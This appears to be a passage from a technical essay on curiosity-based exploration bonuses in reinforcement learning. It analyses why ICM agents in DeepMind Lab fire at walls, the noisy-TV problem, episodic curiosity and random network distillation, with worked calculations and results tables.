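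This objection is much weaker against the no-reward result. When the bonus is the only reward, multiplying it by 0.55 or by 0.01 doesn't change which behaviour earns the most of it. The weight then matters only relative to the entropy term, and a smaller weight would mainly make the agent more random. That would probably have raised its coverage, but only towards the 191 cells that a random agent covers.

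### Similar behaviour in other studies

Agents can fail to explore in DeepMind Lab for different reasons. In *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019), the agent starts in the middle of a map with two corridors. One has apples worth 0.05 each, and the other has a single reward of 1 at the far end. The baseline methods often settled for the apples instead of reaching the large reward. A method with a separate policy for exploring could ignore the apples for a while, and it found the large reward in every run. The distraction was a small task reward near the start, so the experiment isn't evidence for or against the firing result.

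*Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025) describes a closer case, in two-dimensional platform games. The agent earned its reward by reaching situations where a learned model of the game was uncertain. It mostly moved forward, jumped over obstacles and got past enemies, as its designers hoped. In the game Smurfs, however, it sometimes stood and waited for an enemy to attack. The attack made the character disappear and the camera move before the character came back, which seems to have raised the model's uncertainty without the agent needing a weapon.

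## Why does firing at a wall pay so well?

An ICM agent gets a bonus whenever its forward model predicts badly, which can happen for reasons unrelated to new places. The most likely explanation for the firing is that the model got better at predicting corridors during training but stayed bad at predicting shots. The agent could then get a larger bonus from a wall it had just shot than from a room it had never entered.

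### Four sources of error

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists the causes of prediction error. The table adapts that list to a maze, with invented examples.

| Source of error | Example | Does practice remove it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little experience | The first look into an unfamiliar kind of room | Yes |
| Randomness | A screen that shows a random picture every second | No |
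| A model too weak for the dynamics | Light from a shot spreading over a patterned wall | Only as far as the model can represent the pattern |
| Facts the agent cannot see | A door that opens on a hidden timer | No, unless the agent gets more information |

Burda and colleagues treat the last two rows as a single cause, a model that doesn't match the problem. They also add a cause missing from the table, that training may fail to find the best predictor the network could represent. ICM is vulnerable to this because its encoder keeps learning. The features of the same room change during training, so the forward model's prediction targets change too, as they point out in their large-scale study of curiosity.

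Only the error in the first row makes a useful bonus. The agent can't distinguish it from the other errors, because the bonus is a single number and an error of 0.3 from a new room looks the same as an error of 0.3 from a flickering screen.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the standard terms for the two clearest cases. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and remains even with infinite data. The case of a weak model fits neither term very well, because the outcome isn't random, yet more data won't help a network that is too small to use it.

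### What randomness pays

In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues define the surprise of an observation as −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to it. Suppose a television has ten channels and a button that switches to one at random. A perfect model assigns each channel a probability of 1/10, so every press, even the thousandth, produces a surprise of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

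That average is the entropy of the event. For outcomes with true probabilities p, it is

H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event with a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. If the model's probabilities q differ from the true ones, the agent earns more than the entropy on average:

expected surprise = H(p) + D(p‖q)

D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the truth, and it is zero when the two agree. Training can shrink D but doesn't affect the entropy H, so the bonus settles at H instead of zero, even with infinite experience. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) makes this point and compares the situation to betting on a hidden die. Someone who understands the game perfectly still can't say whether a bet on six will win, and further bets would teach them nothing.

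ICM uses squared error instead of a logarithm, so its bonus levels off at a different value. The best prediction under squared error is the average outcome, and the error that remains is the variance. Suppose one feature comes out as 0 or 1 with equal probability whenever the agent presses a certain button. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25. With its scaling factor at 1, ICM halves that error, and the agent keeps earning a bonus of 0.125 per press.

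A perfect model doesn't solve the problem, as *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* proves for a small invented machine. The machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice to inspect the machine or not. Inspecting it reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches off a display. If the agent skips the inspection, the display keeps running. It shows a digit that depends on the button the agent presses and a colour that depends on a fair coin.

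The first observation gives 2 bits of surprise either way. After that, the running display gives 1 bit each time the agent looks at it, because of the coin, while the dark display gives none. For any discount factor below 1, every policy that maximises surprise skips the inspection. The agent in the proof already knows how the display works and makes the best possible forecasts, so the problem is the reward, and better learning wouldn't fix it.

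### A shot is not random

Savinov and Lillicrap write that the result of tagging a wall should be predictable in theory, but that predicting it seems to require a deeper knowledge of physics than a standard agent has. On their account, the shot belongs in the third row of the table. It affects the agent like a television with random channels, even though its result need not be random.

Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, gives the digits of pi as an extreme example of something predictable in principle that looks random in practice. A very short program computes all the decimal digits, but a simple statistical learner that sees only the most recent ones will predict the next no better than chance. An agent with such a model would earn as much reward for surprise from the digits of pi as from the ten-channel television.

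Savinov and Lillicrap offer no measurement to support their explanation. In the supplement to the paper, Savinov and colleagues more cautiously attribute the firing to the difficulty of predicting the future, which they say could come from facts the agent can't see, a model that isn't rich enough, or randomness. They then tested only randomness, by adding it to the mazes.

The moving light may explain the high reward better than the hidden ammunition count does. In the published clip, the light sweeps across the wall, and each of the agent's decisions lasts four frames, so the light will have moved by the next observation. If the forward model can't infer how long ago the agent fired, it can't predict where the light will be. The ammunition count could also play some part, since the agents saw no counter and couldn't tell when the gadget was about to run out. This can explain a prediction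 error when the gadget runs out, but hardly one at every earlier shot.

The model's lack of experience may also contribute. Every episode has new wall textures, so the model has to predict how an unfamiliar pattern will look under a bright light. It could in principle learn a general rule for this, but until it does, it will keep making prediction errors in each new maze.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations without training another agent. They could record a few thousand shots and train forward models on them, varying the network size and the number of past frames used as input. If a larger network removed most of the prediction error, the original model was too weak. If extra frames removed it, the model was missing information. Savinov and colleagues report no such test, so the weak model is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

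### From white noise to a remote control

The objection is almost as old as the idea of rewarding an agent for surprise. In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction errors. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (Schmidhuber, 2005), he called that proposal's assumption that the model would improve wherever its error was high optimistic.

Schmidhuber had changed his mind by the following year. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) says that in a partly random world, the controller will focus on whatever is inherently unpredictable and keep collecting reward, although its model can't be expected to improve. It also mentions the related problem that some parts of an environment follow rules that are difficult to learn. The paper therefore covers both the television and the wall, 27 years before the DeepMind Lab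 experiments. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead of error.

*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes an agent sitting in front of a screen full of white noise; the 1991 paper doesn't mention a television. Schmidhuber used the screen again in his 2010 overview, where he compared it with a dark room. The agent can soon predict everything in the dark room but can never predict the noise. He argued that both should count as boring because neither leaves the agent anything to learn.

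Schmidhuber's screen shows noise whatever the agent does. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* distinguishes this passive noise from action-triggered noise, which appears when the agent presses a button, as on a remote control. This matters because a bonus can change an agent's behaviour only if some actions earn more of it than others.

The agent could not choose whether to watch the white noise that Pathak and colleagues put on the screen. If the noise comes from a television in one room instead, the agent earns more reward by staying there and watching, but it has to find the television first.

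Action-triggered noise gives an agent novelty reward on demand, and the gadget in DeepMind Lab is a particularly convenient source of such noise because the agent always carries it and can fire it at any wall. An untrained policy fires more than once a second, so it finds this reward almost at once, while it may take many episodes to come across a distant goal.

### The television in the Unity maze

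Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in 2018. Their agents had shown no sign of the problem in ordinary games, so the researchers built an environment in the Unity game engine to provoke it.

The maze has nine rooms. The agent starts in the room farthest from the goal and earns a task reward of 1 for reaching it. It can move forward, look 15 degrees to the left or right, or do nothing. Plain PPO never found the goal, while agents that also received a surprise bonus typically learned to reach it every time. So far this resembles My Way Home, the ViZDoom maze where ICM had succeeded.

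They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They trained some agents with features learned by an inverse model, as in ICM, and others with features from an untrained random network. The television slowed learning drastically, but with long enough training, some agents learned to reach the goal consistently.

In the published experiment, the television delayed an agent with a task reward for a long time, but some runs overcame the delay. Later accounts often make the result sound more permanent. Savinov and colleagues write that the agent in this experiment "learns to switch channels forever", and Savinov and Lillicrap predict that an agent rewarded for surprise would eventually stay in front of the television for good. This may well be true of an agent without a task reward. Burda and colleagues give learning curves instead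 of a count of the runs that overcame the delay, and they normally averaged three runs per curve, so the experiment shows that a television can delay an agent but doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often the agent escapes.

It isn't clear how the successful agents escaped. An agent with a partly random policy may occasionally have wandered off and found the goal. After enough such accidents, the task reward could outweigh the bonus for watching the television, if that bonus was small enough. The outcome would then depend heavily on the bonus's weight, which was much larger in DeepMind Lab than in ViZDoom.

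### Why ICM's filter lets the flash through

Pathak and colleagues wanted ICM's features to represent everything the agent controls. The agent controls its own gadget, so a shot doesn't count as a distraction that the encoder should leave out.

Firing makes light appear on the wall, and none of the other eight actions does. The inverse model has to guess which action was taken, so the light is an excellent clue, and training pushes the encoder to represent it. This explanation is an inference from ICM's design. Savinov and colleagues attribute the firing to its hard-to-predict results, but do not trace it to the inverse model.

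ICM's forward model receives the agent's action as an input. If the features recorded only whether the wall was lit, the model could learn to predict "lit" after every shot, and the bonus would soon disappear. For firing to keep producing a bonus, the features must also include some detail that the model predicts incorrectly, such as how far the light has spread.

The encoder processes each observation separately, so the inverse model can detect that a television's channel has changed only if different channels produce different features. But if the features identify the channel, the forward model has to predict which channel comes next, and it can't.

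The case for the gadget is weaker. Light from one shot may still be on the wall when the agent fires the next, in which case the inverse model would have to compare two stages of the flash to detect the new shot. But firing is also the only one of the nine actions that doesn't normally move the agent, so a still view already suggests a shot, unless a wall is blocking the agent's way. The encoder may not need the details of the flash, but the inverse loss doesn't penalise it for keeping them.

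Jarrett and colleagues write that features from an inverse model can filter out noise that is independent of the agent, but may fail when the noise depends on its actions. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) makes the same criticism and cites the remote-control experiment as the demonstration. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) analyses ICM's bonus for a screen that changes at random when the agent takes a particular action. The prediction error is highest while the agent watches the screen and falls when it looks away, so training favours what the paper calls a "reward-hacking policy".

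The Unity maze is the closest thing to a direct test of the filter. The television slowed both the agent that used ICM's features and the one that used a random network, which has no inverse model and isn't designed to filter anything out. If ICM's features had filtered out the channel changes, the agent that used them should have learned at about its usual speed.

### Firing against exploring, in numbers

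An agent choosing between firing and exploring compares their discounted totals, so a small bonus that never fades can beat a larger one that does. As an invented example, suppose firing earns a bonus of 0.5 a step forever, while exploring earns 0.4 a step for the first 100 steps and 0.05 a step afterwards, when little is left to discover. The discount factor is 0.99, which Burda and colleagues used for novelty bonuses in many of their experiments.

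A constant bonus b that lasts for ever is worth b/(1 − γ), so firing is worth

0.5 / 0.01 = 50

The first 100 steps of exploring are worth

0.4 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 25.4

and the rest are worth

0.99¹⁰⁰ × 0.05 / 0.01 ≈ 1.8

Exploring is worth about 27 in total, a little over half the value of firing. To match firing, the reward for exploring would have to be about 0.76 per step for those first 100 steps. Firing has an even larger advantage for a more patient agent. At a discount factor of 0.999, firing is worth 500 and exploring about 83.

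The task reward may not change the decision either. Suppose the agent knows that a goal worth 10 lies 100 steps away. Discounting reduces the goal's value to 3.7, so walking there earns 29.0, including the exploration bonus along the way. Firing for the same 100 steps earns 31.7. The real ICM agents did reach goals, so firing must have earned less relative to a goal than it does in this example, or earned this much only some of the time.

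Ammunition also runs out in DeepMind Lab. The next table compares some plans for an agent with 50 shots (an invented figure), using the same bonuses as before.

| Plan | Discounted bonus |
| --- | --- |
| Explore and never fire | 27.2 |
| Explore for 100 steps, then fire 50 shots, then go on exploring | 33.7 |
| Fire 50 shots, then explore | 36.2 |
| Fire for ever, with unlimited ammunition | 50.0 |

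Limited ammunition makes firing less valuable, but the best plan is still to use it all first. Firing only postpones the rewards for exploring the rest of the maze. At a discount factor of 0.99, postponing a return of 27.2 by one step reduces its value by about 0.27, so a shot that gives a reward of 0.5 is worth the delay. Once the reward for exploring has faded to 0.05 a step, a one-step delay reduces the return by only 0.05, and even a shot with little novelty is worth firing.

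The calculation is consistent with the agents firing until they ran out of ammunition, but it also predicts that they would then explore. In the mazes without a fire action, the agents hardly explored. The calculation allows only two choices, but a real maze offers others, such as staying close to a richly textured wall, which needs no ammunition.

So far we have assumed that the bonus for firing stays fixed. If the shot is predictable in principle, the model may slowly get better at predicting it, and the bonus may shrink. A bonus that starts at 0.5 and halves every 1,000 steps is still worth 46.8 in total, and one that halves every 100 steps is worth 29.7. With unlimited ammunition, the bonus would have to halve about every 80 steps for exploring forever to be worth more than firing forever.

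These figures compress the timescale. ICM keeps what it has learned between episodes, and its forward model improves over millions of decisions, not over a single walk of 100 steps. The bonuses for walking and firing are therefore roughly constant within an episode, but which one is larger changes during training. Early on, the model predicts everything badly, so walking through the maze may earn the larger bonus. Later, it has learned what corridors generally look like, even in mazes it has never seen, but it still predicts the results of shots badly.

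That would explain why coverage in the mazes without a task reward rose at first, peaked and then fell. Savinov and colleagues didn't publish the average bonus for each action during training, which would have shown whether the two crossed over. If they did, a larger forward model should eventually reduce the bonus for firing at the wall and send the agent back into the maze, but it wouldn't help with a television that shows random channels.

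## Does paying for distance from memory solve the problem?

Savinov and colleagues proposed episodic curiosity, a bonus that needs no predictions, as an alternative to surprise. The agent keeps a memory of what it has seen during the episode and earns a bonus when its current view would take many steps to reach from the views in memory. On the Very Sparse maze task, this agent reached more than twice as many goals as the ICM agent, and without a task reward it covered more than six times as much ground. However, the bonus relies on a trained network to compare views, and with a poor network the agent covered far less ground than one acting at random.

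### Training a network to compare views

Savinov and colleagues train a similarity network to estimate whether two views are close together, using the sequence of views from the agent's own play. They need an estimate because the agent has no complete map of which views lead to which, so a shortest-path algorithm can't count the steps between them. The network takes two views and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which should be near 1 if the views are within k steps of each other and near 0 if they are much further apart. In the main DeepMind Lab experiments, k was 5, where a step is one decision by the agent.

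Each training pair comes from a single episode. Two views at most k steps apart count as "close", and two views more than some multiple of k apart count as "far". Savinov and colleagues skip the pairs in between, so the network doesn't train on borderline cases.

The network has two parts. The embedding network turns each view into 512 numbers, and the comparator network takes two of these lists and outputs the score. The agent can therefore process each view once and store the numbers instead of the image.

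Savinov and colleagues tested two versions. In the offline version, the similarity network trains on views collected by an agent taking random actions for 2.5 million decisions, then stays fixed while the policy learns. In the online version, the network trains alongside the policy, on new views every 720,000 decisions. Both versions had the same total budget as the other agents, counting the random play.

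### From scores to a bonus

The memory starts empty in every episode. At each decision, the agent does the following:

1. It computes the 512 numbers for its current view.
2. It scores the view against everything in memory, which gives up to 200 scores.
3. It takes the 90th percentile of the scores, C, as a measure of how familiar the view is.
4. It receives a bonus of α(β − C).
5. If the bonus is above zero, it adds the view to memory, replacing a random entry if the memory is full.

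In DeepMind Lab, α was 0.03 and β was 0.5 (this β is unrelated to the one in ICM). A familiar view with C = 0.9 earns a bonus of 0.03 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.012, and an unfamiliar one with C = 0.1 earns +0.012. An agent that spent a whole episode of 1,800 decisions looking at views with C = 0.9 would lose 21.6 points, more than the reward for two goals. Savinov and Lillicrap show an agent running in circles that earns a bonus on the first lap and a penalty on later ones.

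The choice of β matters most when an episode can end early, because mostly negative bonuses reward the agent for ending the episode and mostly positive ones reward it for prolonging it. Savinov and colleagues recommend 0.5 for episodes of fixed length and 1, which never produces a penalty, for episodes of variable length. They used 1 for a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", whose episodes end when it falls over. With no task reward and a bonus computed from a camera on its body, the ant covered 5.0 grid cells per episode, compared with 1.4 for random movement.

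Savinov and colleagues reason that if every view went into memory, the agent would never earn a bonus, because its current view is always one step from its last. The rule for storing views is meant to prevent this.

### What a shot earns

The same reasoning suggests that firing should earn little reward. The view after a shot is one step from the view before it, so it doesn't count as novel, even if the light on the wall is hard to predict.

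The similarity network's task is also simpler than that of ICM's forward model. The network only has to learn that lit and unlit views of the same patterned wall tend to occur close together in time, not how light spreads over the wall. The random agent that collected the training data could also fire. If it chose evenly among nine actions, about 280,000 of its 2.5 million decisions were attempts to fire, so the network had plenty of examples.

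However, this argument assumes that C is the highest score, so that one close view in memory is enough to make the current view familiar. Savinov and colleagues say the maximum would be a good choice in theory, but a single wrong score can distort it. The algorithm uses the 90th percentile instead, so about a tenth of the memory has to be close to the current view to make it familiar.

The following calculation, which is not from Savinov and colleagues, estimates how this affects firing. Suppose the memory holds 200 views of other places when the agent walks up to a new wall and starts shooting, and the similarity network is perfect, so that views of this wall score 1 against each other and 0 against everything else. After the first shot, C is still 0, because far fewer than 20 stored views show this wall. The agent receives the maximum bonus of 0.015 and stores the view. It keeps receiving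 this bonus until about 20 views of the wall are in memory, which takes about 21 decisions because a new view sometimes overwrites another view of the same wall. From then on, C is 1, and the agent receives −0.015 for every decision it spends there.

Shooting at a new wall earns some reward at first, but the wall yields only about 0.3 in total, compared with 10 for a goal. The agent would earn the same 0.3 by standing there without firing. If the network wrongly treated lit and unlit views as far apart, the agent could earn roughly twice as much, which is still very little.

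Savinov and colleagues saw no persistent firing in the videos of their agent, though they note that PPO's entropy term makes any agent fire occasionally. They don't give firing counts either, but the coverage figures support their observation. Removing the fire action raised the offline version's coverage by only 3.6 percent, from 475 cells to 492, compared with 13.6 percent for the random agent. If coverage grows in proportion to the number of moves, the offline agent fired on about 3 or 4 percent of its decisions. The online version's coverage fell slightly, from 472 to 457, so firing doesn't seem to have limited its coverage.

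### Scores in the mazes

The table gives means and standard deviations over 30 runs. The Grid Oracle, which clears its record of visited cells at the start of each episode, shows how well PPO can do when recognising a place is trivial.

| Agent | Sparse | Very Sparse | Sparse + Doors | Cells covered, no task reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, no bonus | 27.0 ± 5.1 | 8.6 ± 4.3 | 1.5 ± 0.1 | 191 ± 12 |
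| Episodic curiosity, offline | 26.2 ± 1.9 | 24.7 ± 2.2 | 8.5 ± 0.6 | 475 ± 8 |
| Episodic curiosity, online | 41.6 ± 1.7 | 40.5 ± 1.1 | 19.8 ± 0.5 | 472 ± 18 |
| Grid Oracle | 56.7 ± 1.3 | 54.3 ± 1.2 | 29.4 ± 0.5 | 796 ± 2 |

Using only images, the online version reached about four goals per episode on Very Sparse, three quarters of the oracle's score. The offline version reached about two and a half, and it did no better than plain PPO on the easy Sparse task.

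It isn't clear why the online version found so many more goals than the offline one. The two covered the same amount of ground without a task reward, so a general advantage in exploring can't fully explain the difference.

In ViZDoom's My Way Home, episodic curiosity reached a 100 percent success rate from all three kinds of start, at least twice as fast as ICM, but with only three runs of each.

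Savinov and colleagues also tested two levels where task rewards are frequent. In a puzzle with keys and doors, the offline version of their bonus scored 19.9 and the online version 22.9, against 22.8 for plain PPO. With 30 runs and standard deviations below 1, chance can't explain the offline version's lower score, so their conclusion that the bonus doesn't significantly hurt performance in these levels is too generous to that version. In the other level, where the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones, the Grid Oracle did worst, with 8.97 against PPO's 9.41. The videos show its agent running around too much and sometimes missing good objects.

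Training with this method also took 1.84 times as long as with plain PPO, compared with 1.09 times for ICM. The similarity network has 13 million parameters, while PPO alone has 1.7 million. Savinov and colleagues took the network's design from earlier work and think a much smaller one might be enough.

### When the similarity network is poor

Savinov and colleagues damaged or replaced the similarity network in several ways and trained the offline version with each.

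| Similarity network | Cells covered, no task reward | Very Sparse score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete, trained on the matching level | 475 | 24.7 |
| Random embedding, trained comparator | 392 | 16.2 |
| Trained on Sparse + Doors | 376 | 16.2 |
| Trained on 30 different levels together | 348 | 19.3 |
| Trained on the key-and-door puzzle | 320 | 18.5 |
| Trained embedding, no comparator | 48 | 5.8 |
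| Trained on the object-collecting level | 43 | 0.8 |
| None (plain PPO) | 191 | 8.6 |

The network transfers reasonably well between similar levels, and even a random embedding beats plain PPO. But two of the substitutes did much worse than using no bonus.

The version without a comparator scores two views by taking the dot product of their embeddings. This network classified 78 percent of test pairs correctly, against about 93 percent for the complete one. That difference of about 15 percentage points separated an agent that covered two and a half times as much ground as a random one from an agent that covered a quarter as much. Savinov and colleagues found that the dot product also reaches 93 percent if the two views go through separate embedding networks, but they report no exploration scores for that design.

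An agent using this network covered 43 cells, even fewer than the ICM agent's 72. Savinov and colleagues suggest that it failed because the object-collecting level is a single room with fixed textures, whereas the mazes have many rooms and new textures in each episode.

An uninformative bonus would probably leave the agent wandering roughly at random, so a result this far below 191 suggests that the bonus was leading it to behave worse. The agent maximises the bonus, so if the network wrongly scores some easily reached views as far from everything in memory, the agent can get a larger bonus by producing those views than by exploring. This would be the ICM agent's problem again, except that the errors would be in comparison rather than prediction. Savinov and colleagues don't describe how these agents behaved, so this is only a plausible explanation.

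Other settings mattered less. Varying k between 2 and 10 gave coverage between 378 and 475, and a similarity network trained on only 100,000 decisions still gave coverage of 357. Varying the memory size between 100 and 500 views kept coverage between 447 and 475.

The percentile rule may explain why a larger memory didn't help. A place counts as familiar only when it takes up about a tenth of the memory, so at most ten places can be familiar at once, whether the memory holds 100 views or 500. In a big maze, the agent might therefore be rewarded again for a room it had passed through early in the episode.

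### A television on the agent's screen

Savinov and Lillicrap argue that a television with random channels would soon stop attracting their agent because, although the next channel is unpredictable, every show is in memory after a while. Savinov and colleagues tested this by filling the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a television that moved with the agent.

The experiments used three kinds of display. The first shows a picture of an animal, and the agent has an extra action that switches it to a random picture from a set of 3, 10 or 30. The second shows new noise at every step, whatever the agent does. The third shows noise that changes only when the agent takes the extra action. The table gives the mean scores on Very Sparse.

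| Agent | No television | 3 pictures | 10 pictures | 30 pictures | Noise at every step | Noise on demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, no bonus | 8.6 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| PPO with ICM | 11.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Episodic curiosity, offline | 24.7 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 7.4 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Episodic curiosity, online | 40.5 | 20.5 | 17.8 | 16.8 | 26.0 | 12.5 |
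| Grid Oracle | 54.3 | 35.4 | 35.9 | 36.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 |

Episodic curiosity scored higher than plain PPO and ICM with every television, but the margin was sometimes tiny. With the 30-picture television, its offline version scored 7.4 and plain PPO scored 6.3. ICM scored lower than plain PPO every time.

Some of the damage from the television is unrelated to the bonus. On the easier Sparse task, plain PPO, which has no bonus, dropped from 27.0 to between 8.5 and 11.6. The television hides a quarter of the view, and the policy network has to learn to ignore it. The Grid Oracle is a useful control because its bonus depends only on the agent's position. On Very Sparse, it kept about two thirds of its score with every television.

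By that standard, noise at every step did not harm the online version's bonus, since the agent kept 64 percent of its score, about the same share as the oracle. But it kept only 41 percent with 30 pictures and 31 percent with noise on demand. The offline version kept 54 percent with noise at every step and 30 percent with 30 pictures. So the television does more damage when the agent controls it, as with ICM, though episodic curiosity starts from much higher scores.

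The offline version's score fell from 13.8 to 10.2 to 7.4 as the number of pictures grew. The number wouldn't have mattered if the similarity network had fully learned that every channel is one button press away. A likely reason, which Savinov and colleagues don't test, is that the pictures give the network a misleading clue. A picture stays up until the agent presses the button, so two views with the same picture were probably close together in time.

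Whether two views show the same picture is a stronger clue to how far apart they are when the set of pictures is larger. Suppose the random agent that collects the training data picks evenly among ten actions. With 30 pictures, two views five steps apart show the same picture about 60 percent of the time, and two unrelated views do so about 3 percent of the time. With three pictures, the figures are about 73 and 33 percent. A network that uses this clue will score a view with a different picture as far away, so pressing the button to change the picture earns a bonus.

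The memory can't fully correct for this either. If each picture must fill a tenth of the memory before it becomes familiar, at most ten of the 30 can be familiar at once. Noise at every step gives no such clue, because no two views share a pattern. If this explanation is right, noise on demand should be the worst case. It was for the online version but not for the offline one, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

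### From close or far to a distance

Later methods still compared the current view with past ones, but in different ways. *Never Give Up*, from 2020, describes a bonus that combines novelty within the episode with novelty over the agent's whole life. The lifelong part fades as a state becomes familiar across episodes. The episodic memory stores features learned the same way as ICM's, so the same distractions could get into memory. Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-Term Novelty-Based Exploration*, group similar states into clusters and estimate how often the agent has visited each one.

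The most direct successor to episodic curiosity replaces the close-or-far classifier with a distance. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, tested the classifier on a spiral maze, using 100 episodes of 50 steps as training data. It recognised nearby positions but gave similar scores to most of the others, so it couldn't tell a moderately distant place from a very distant one. Their own measure increased steadily along the spiral. They define the distance from x to y as

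d(x, y) = log [ p(y | y) / p(y | x) ]

where p(y | x) is the discounted probability of being at y at some later time after starting from x. An equivalent formula is −log E[γᴴ], where H is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. If the trip always takes the same number of steps, the distance is that number times log(1/γ). At γ = 0.99 a place one step away has a distance of 0.01, and a place 100 steps away has a distance of 1.

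A network can learn the distance without being given these probabilities in advance. It is trained to distinguish real pairs, which consist of a view and a later view from the same episode, from mismatched pairs. The bonus is the smallest distance from any earlier view in the episode to the current one. Jiang and colleagues found that this minimum worked better than the alternatives they tested, including a 10 percent quantile, the nearest equivalent of Savinov and colleagues' percentile. They attribute this to the minimum's strictness, since one exact match in memory reduces the bonus to zero.

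The method did well in MiniGrid, the set of two-dimensional grid worlds. In the hardest task, it came close to the best possible score within 20 million steps, about half as many as the strongest competitor needed. It also kept working when Jiang and colleagues added random noise to every observation, while a bonus based on counting visits failed completely. The agent had no control over this noise, so the test doesn't cover the harder case where the agent can trigger noise itself.

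The formula gives some reason to worry about that case. Jiang and colleagues store every view, so the previous view is always in memory and the bonus can't exceed the distance from it. Savinov and colleagues added their storage rule to avoid this. Without the rule, the agent can't earn a large bonus by walking a long way before its next reward. It earns a little for each new view and nothing for an exact repeat. The argument that a shot is only one step away no longer helps, because the view after stepping into a new corridor is only one step away too.

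The distance is also larger for steps that rarely succeed. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with an agent that chooses between a branch where it moves ahead at every step and one where it gets stuck 90 percent of the time. An agent with Jiang and colleagues' bonus chooses the sticky branch. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives a bonus of 0.096 for each new position there, almost ten times the bonus for a position the agent is certain to reach. The same should hold for random pictures. If each press of a button shows one of 30 pictures at random, the first sight of a particular picture earns about 0.26, as much as 26 certain steps. The agent eventually sees all 30 pictures, but with fresh noise it may never run out of new ones. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* reports that agents with this bonus covered the most ground in a noiseless first-person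 maze but lost their lead when an action triggered random images.

Another difficulty with both methods is that the bonus depends on what is in memory, so the same view can earn a reward at one moment and nothing, or a penalty, at another. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the agent's estimates of future reward. They gave their policy a recurrent network, which can carry some record of the past. Savinov and colleagues' policy had no recurrent network, so it had little information about whether the room in front of it was already in memory. They suggested giving the policy access to the memory in future work.

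Mohamed and colleagues drop the episodic memory and reward the agent for reaching states whose futures are hard to predict from what usually follows them. Without task rewards, their agent did about as well as Jiang and colleagues' at moving a simulated ant through a maze, better with a humanoid and in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, and worse with a robot arm. It also covered an entire grid world that contained a region of random colours. They leave images and partial views to future work. Jiang and colleagues tested their bonus on first-person images in the randomly generated 3D mazes of a simulator called MiniWorld, where it matched or beat plain PPO and two other bonuses. That comparison didn't include episodic curiosity, and the agent could only move forward and turn, not fire.

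## Can an agent be paid for learning instead of surprise?

ICM rewards an agent for a prediction error whether or not more experience would remove it. Several later bonuses are designed to reward only the errors an agent can learn from. They set the agent an easier prediction problem, compare several models, subtract the error that noise should cause, or measure how much the predictions improve. In theory, each should make repeated firing less rewarding. Rewarding improvement, known as learning progress, did best in one comparison in a noisy 3D maze, but the margin was small and the agent had nothing to fire.

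### Predicting a fixed network

Burda and colleagues proposed random network distillation (RND), in which the agent doesn't have to predict the future at all. Two networks receive the current view x. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns the view into a list of numbers, f(x). The predictor network trains on the agent's own views to reproduce that list, and its attempt is f̂(x). The bonus is

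bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's numbers are arbitrary, but they are always the same for the same view, so the predictor's error should be small for views like those it has trained on and large for others. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it trained on, the smaller its error on new examples of that digit.

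RND avoids two of the unwanted sources of prediction error, because its target is deterministic and the predictor can be large enough to imitate it. After a shot, the predictor receives the lit wall as its input, so it doesn't have to predict how light will spread over the wall. Firing should therefore earn a bonus only while lit walls are rare in the agent's experience, and they shouldn't stay rare for long because the agent can easily fire again. New wall textures in every maze complicate this, since each new wall looks unfamiliar both lit and unlit. The reward for firing would then depend on how well the predictor generalises from old lit walls to new ones.

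In Atari games, Burda and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the prediction problem. They compared RND with an otherwise identical agent whose predictor had to guess the random features of the next observation. In Montezuma's Revenge, a two-dimensional game with many rooms, RND scored 8,152. The other agent scored 400 and moved back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent couldn't tell whether one more step would take it into the next room.

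Once the RND agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, or stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that it did this because such dangerous situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in its experience. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two further drawbacks: RND needs a well-chosen random network, and its bonus disappears as the predictor learns to generalise.

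A fixed target doesn't help much if the view keeps changing at random. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained PPO with an RND bonus in a flat maze of four rooms. In one room, the agent's observation included a number that changed at random on every step. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in that room as an agent trained with a goal-conditioned method. The goal-conditioned method has no novelty bonus and steers the agent toward places whose learned features resemble those of the goal. The RND agent kept lingering in the noisy room after it had discovered the goal.

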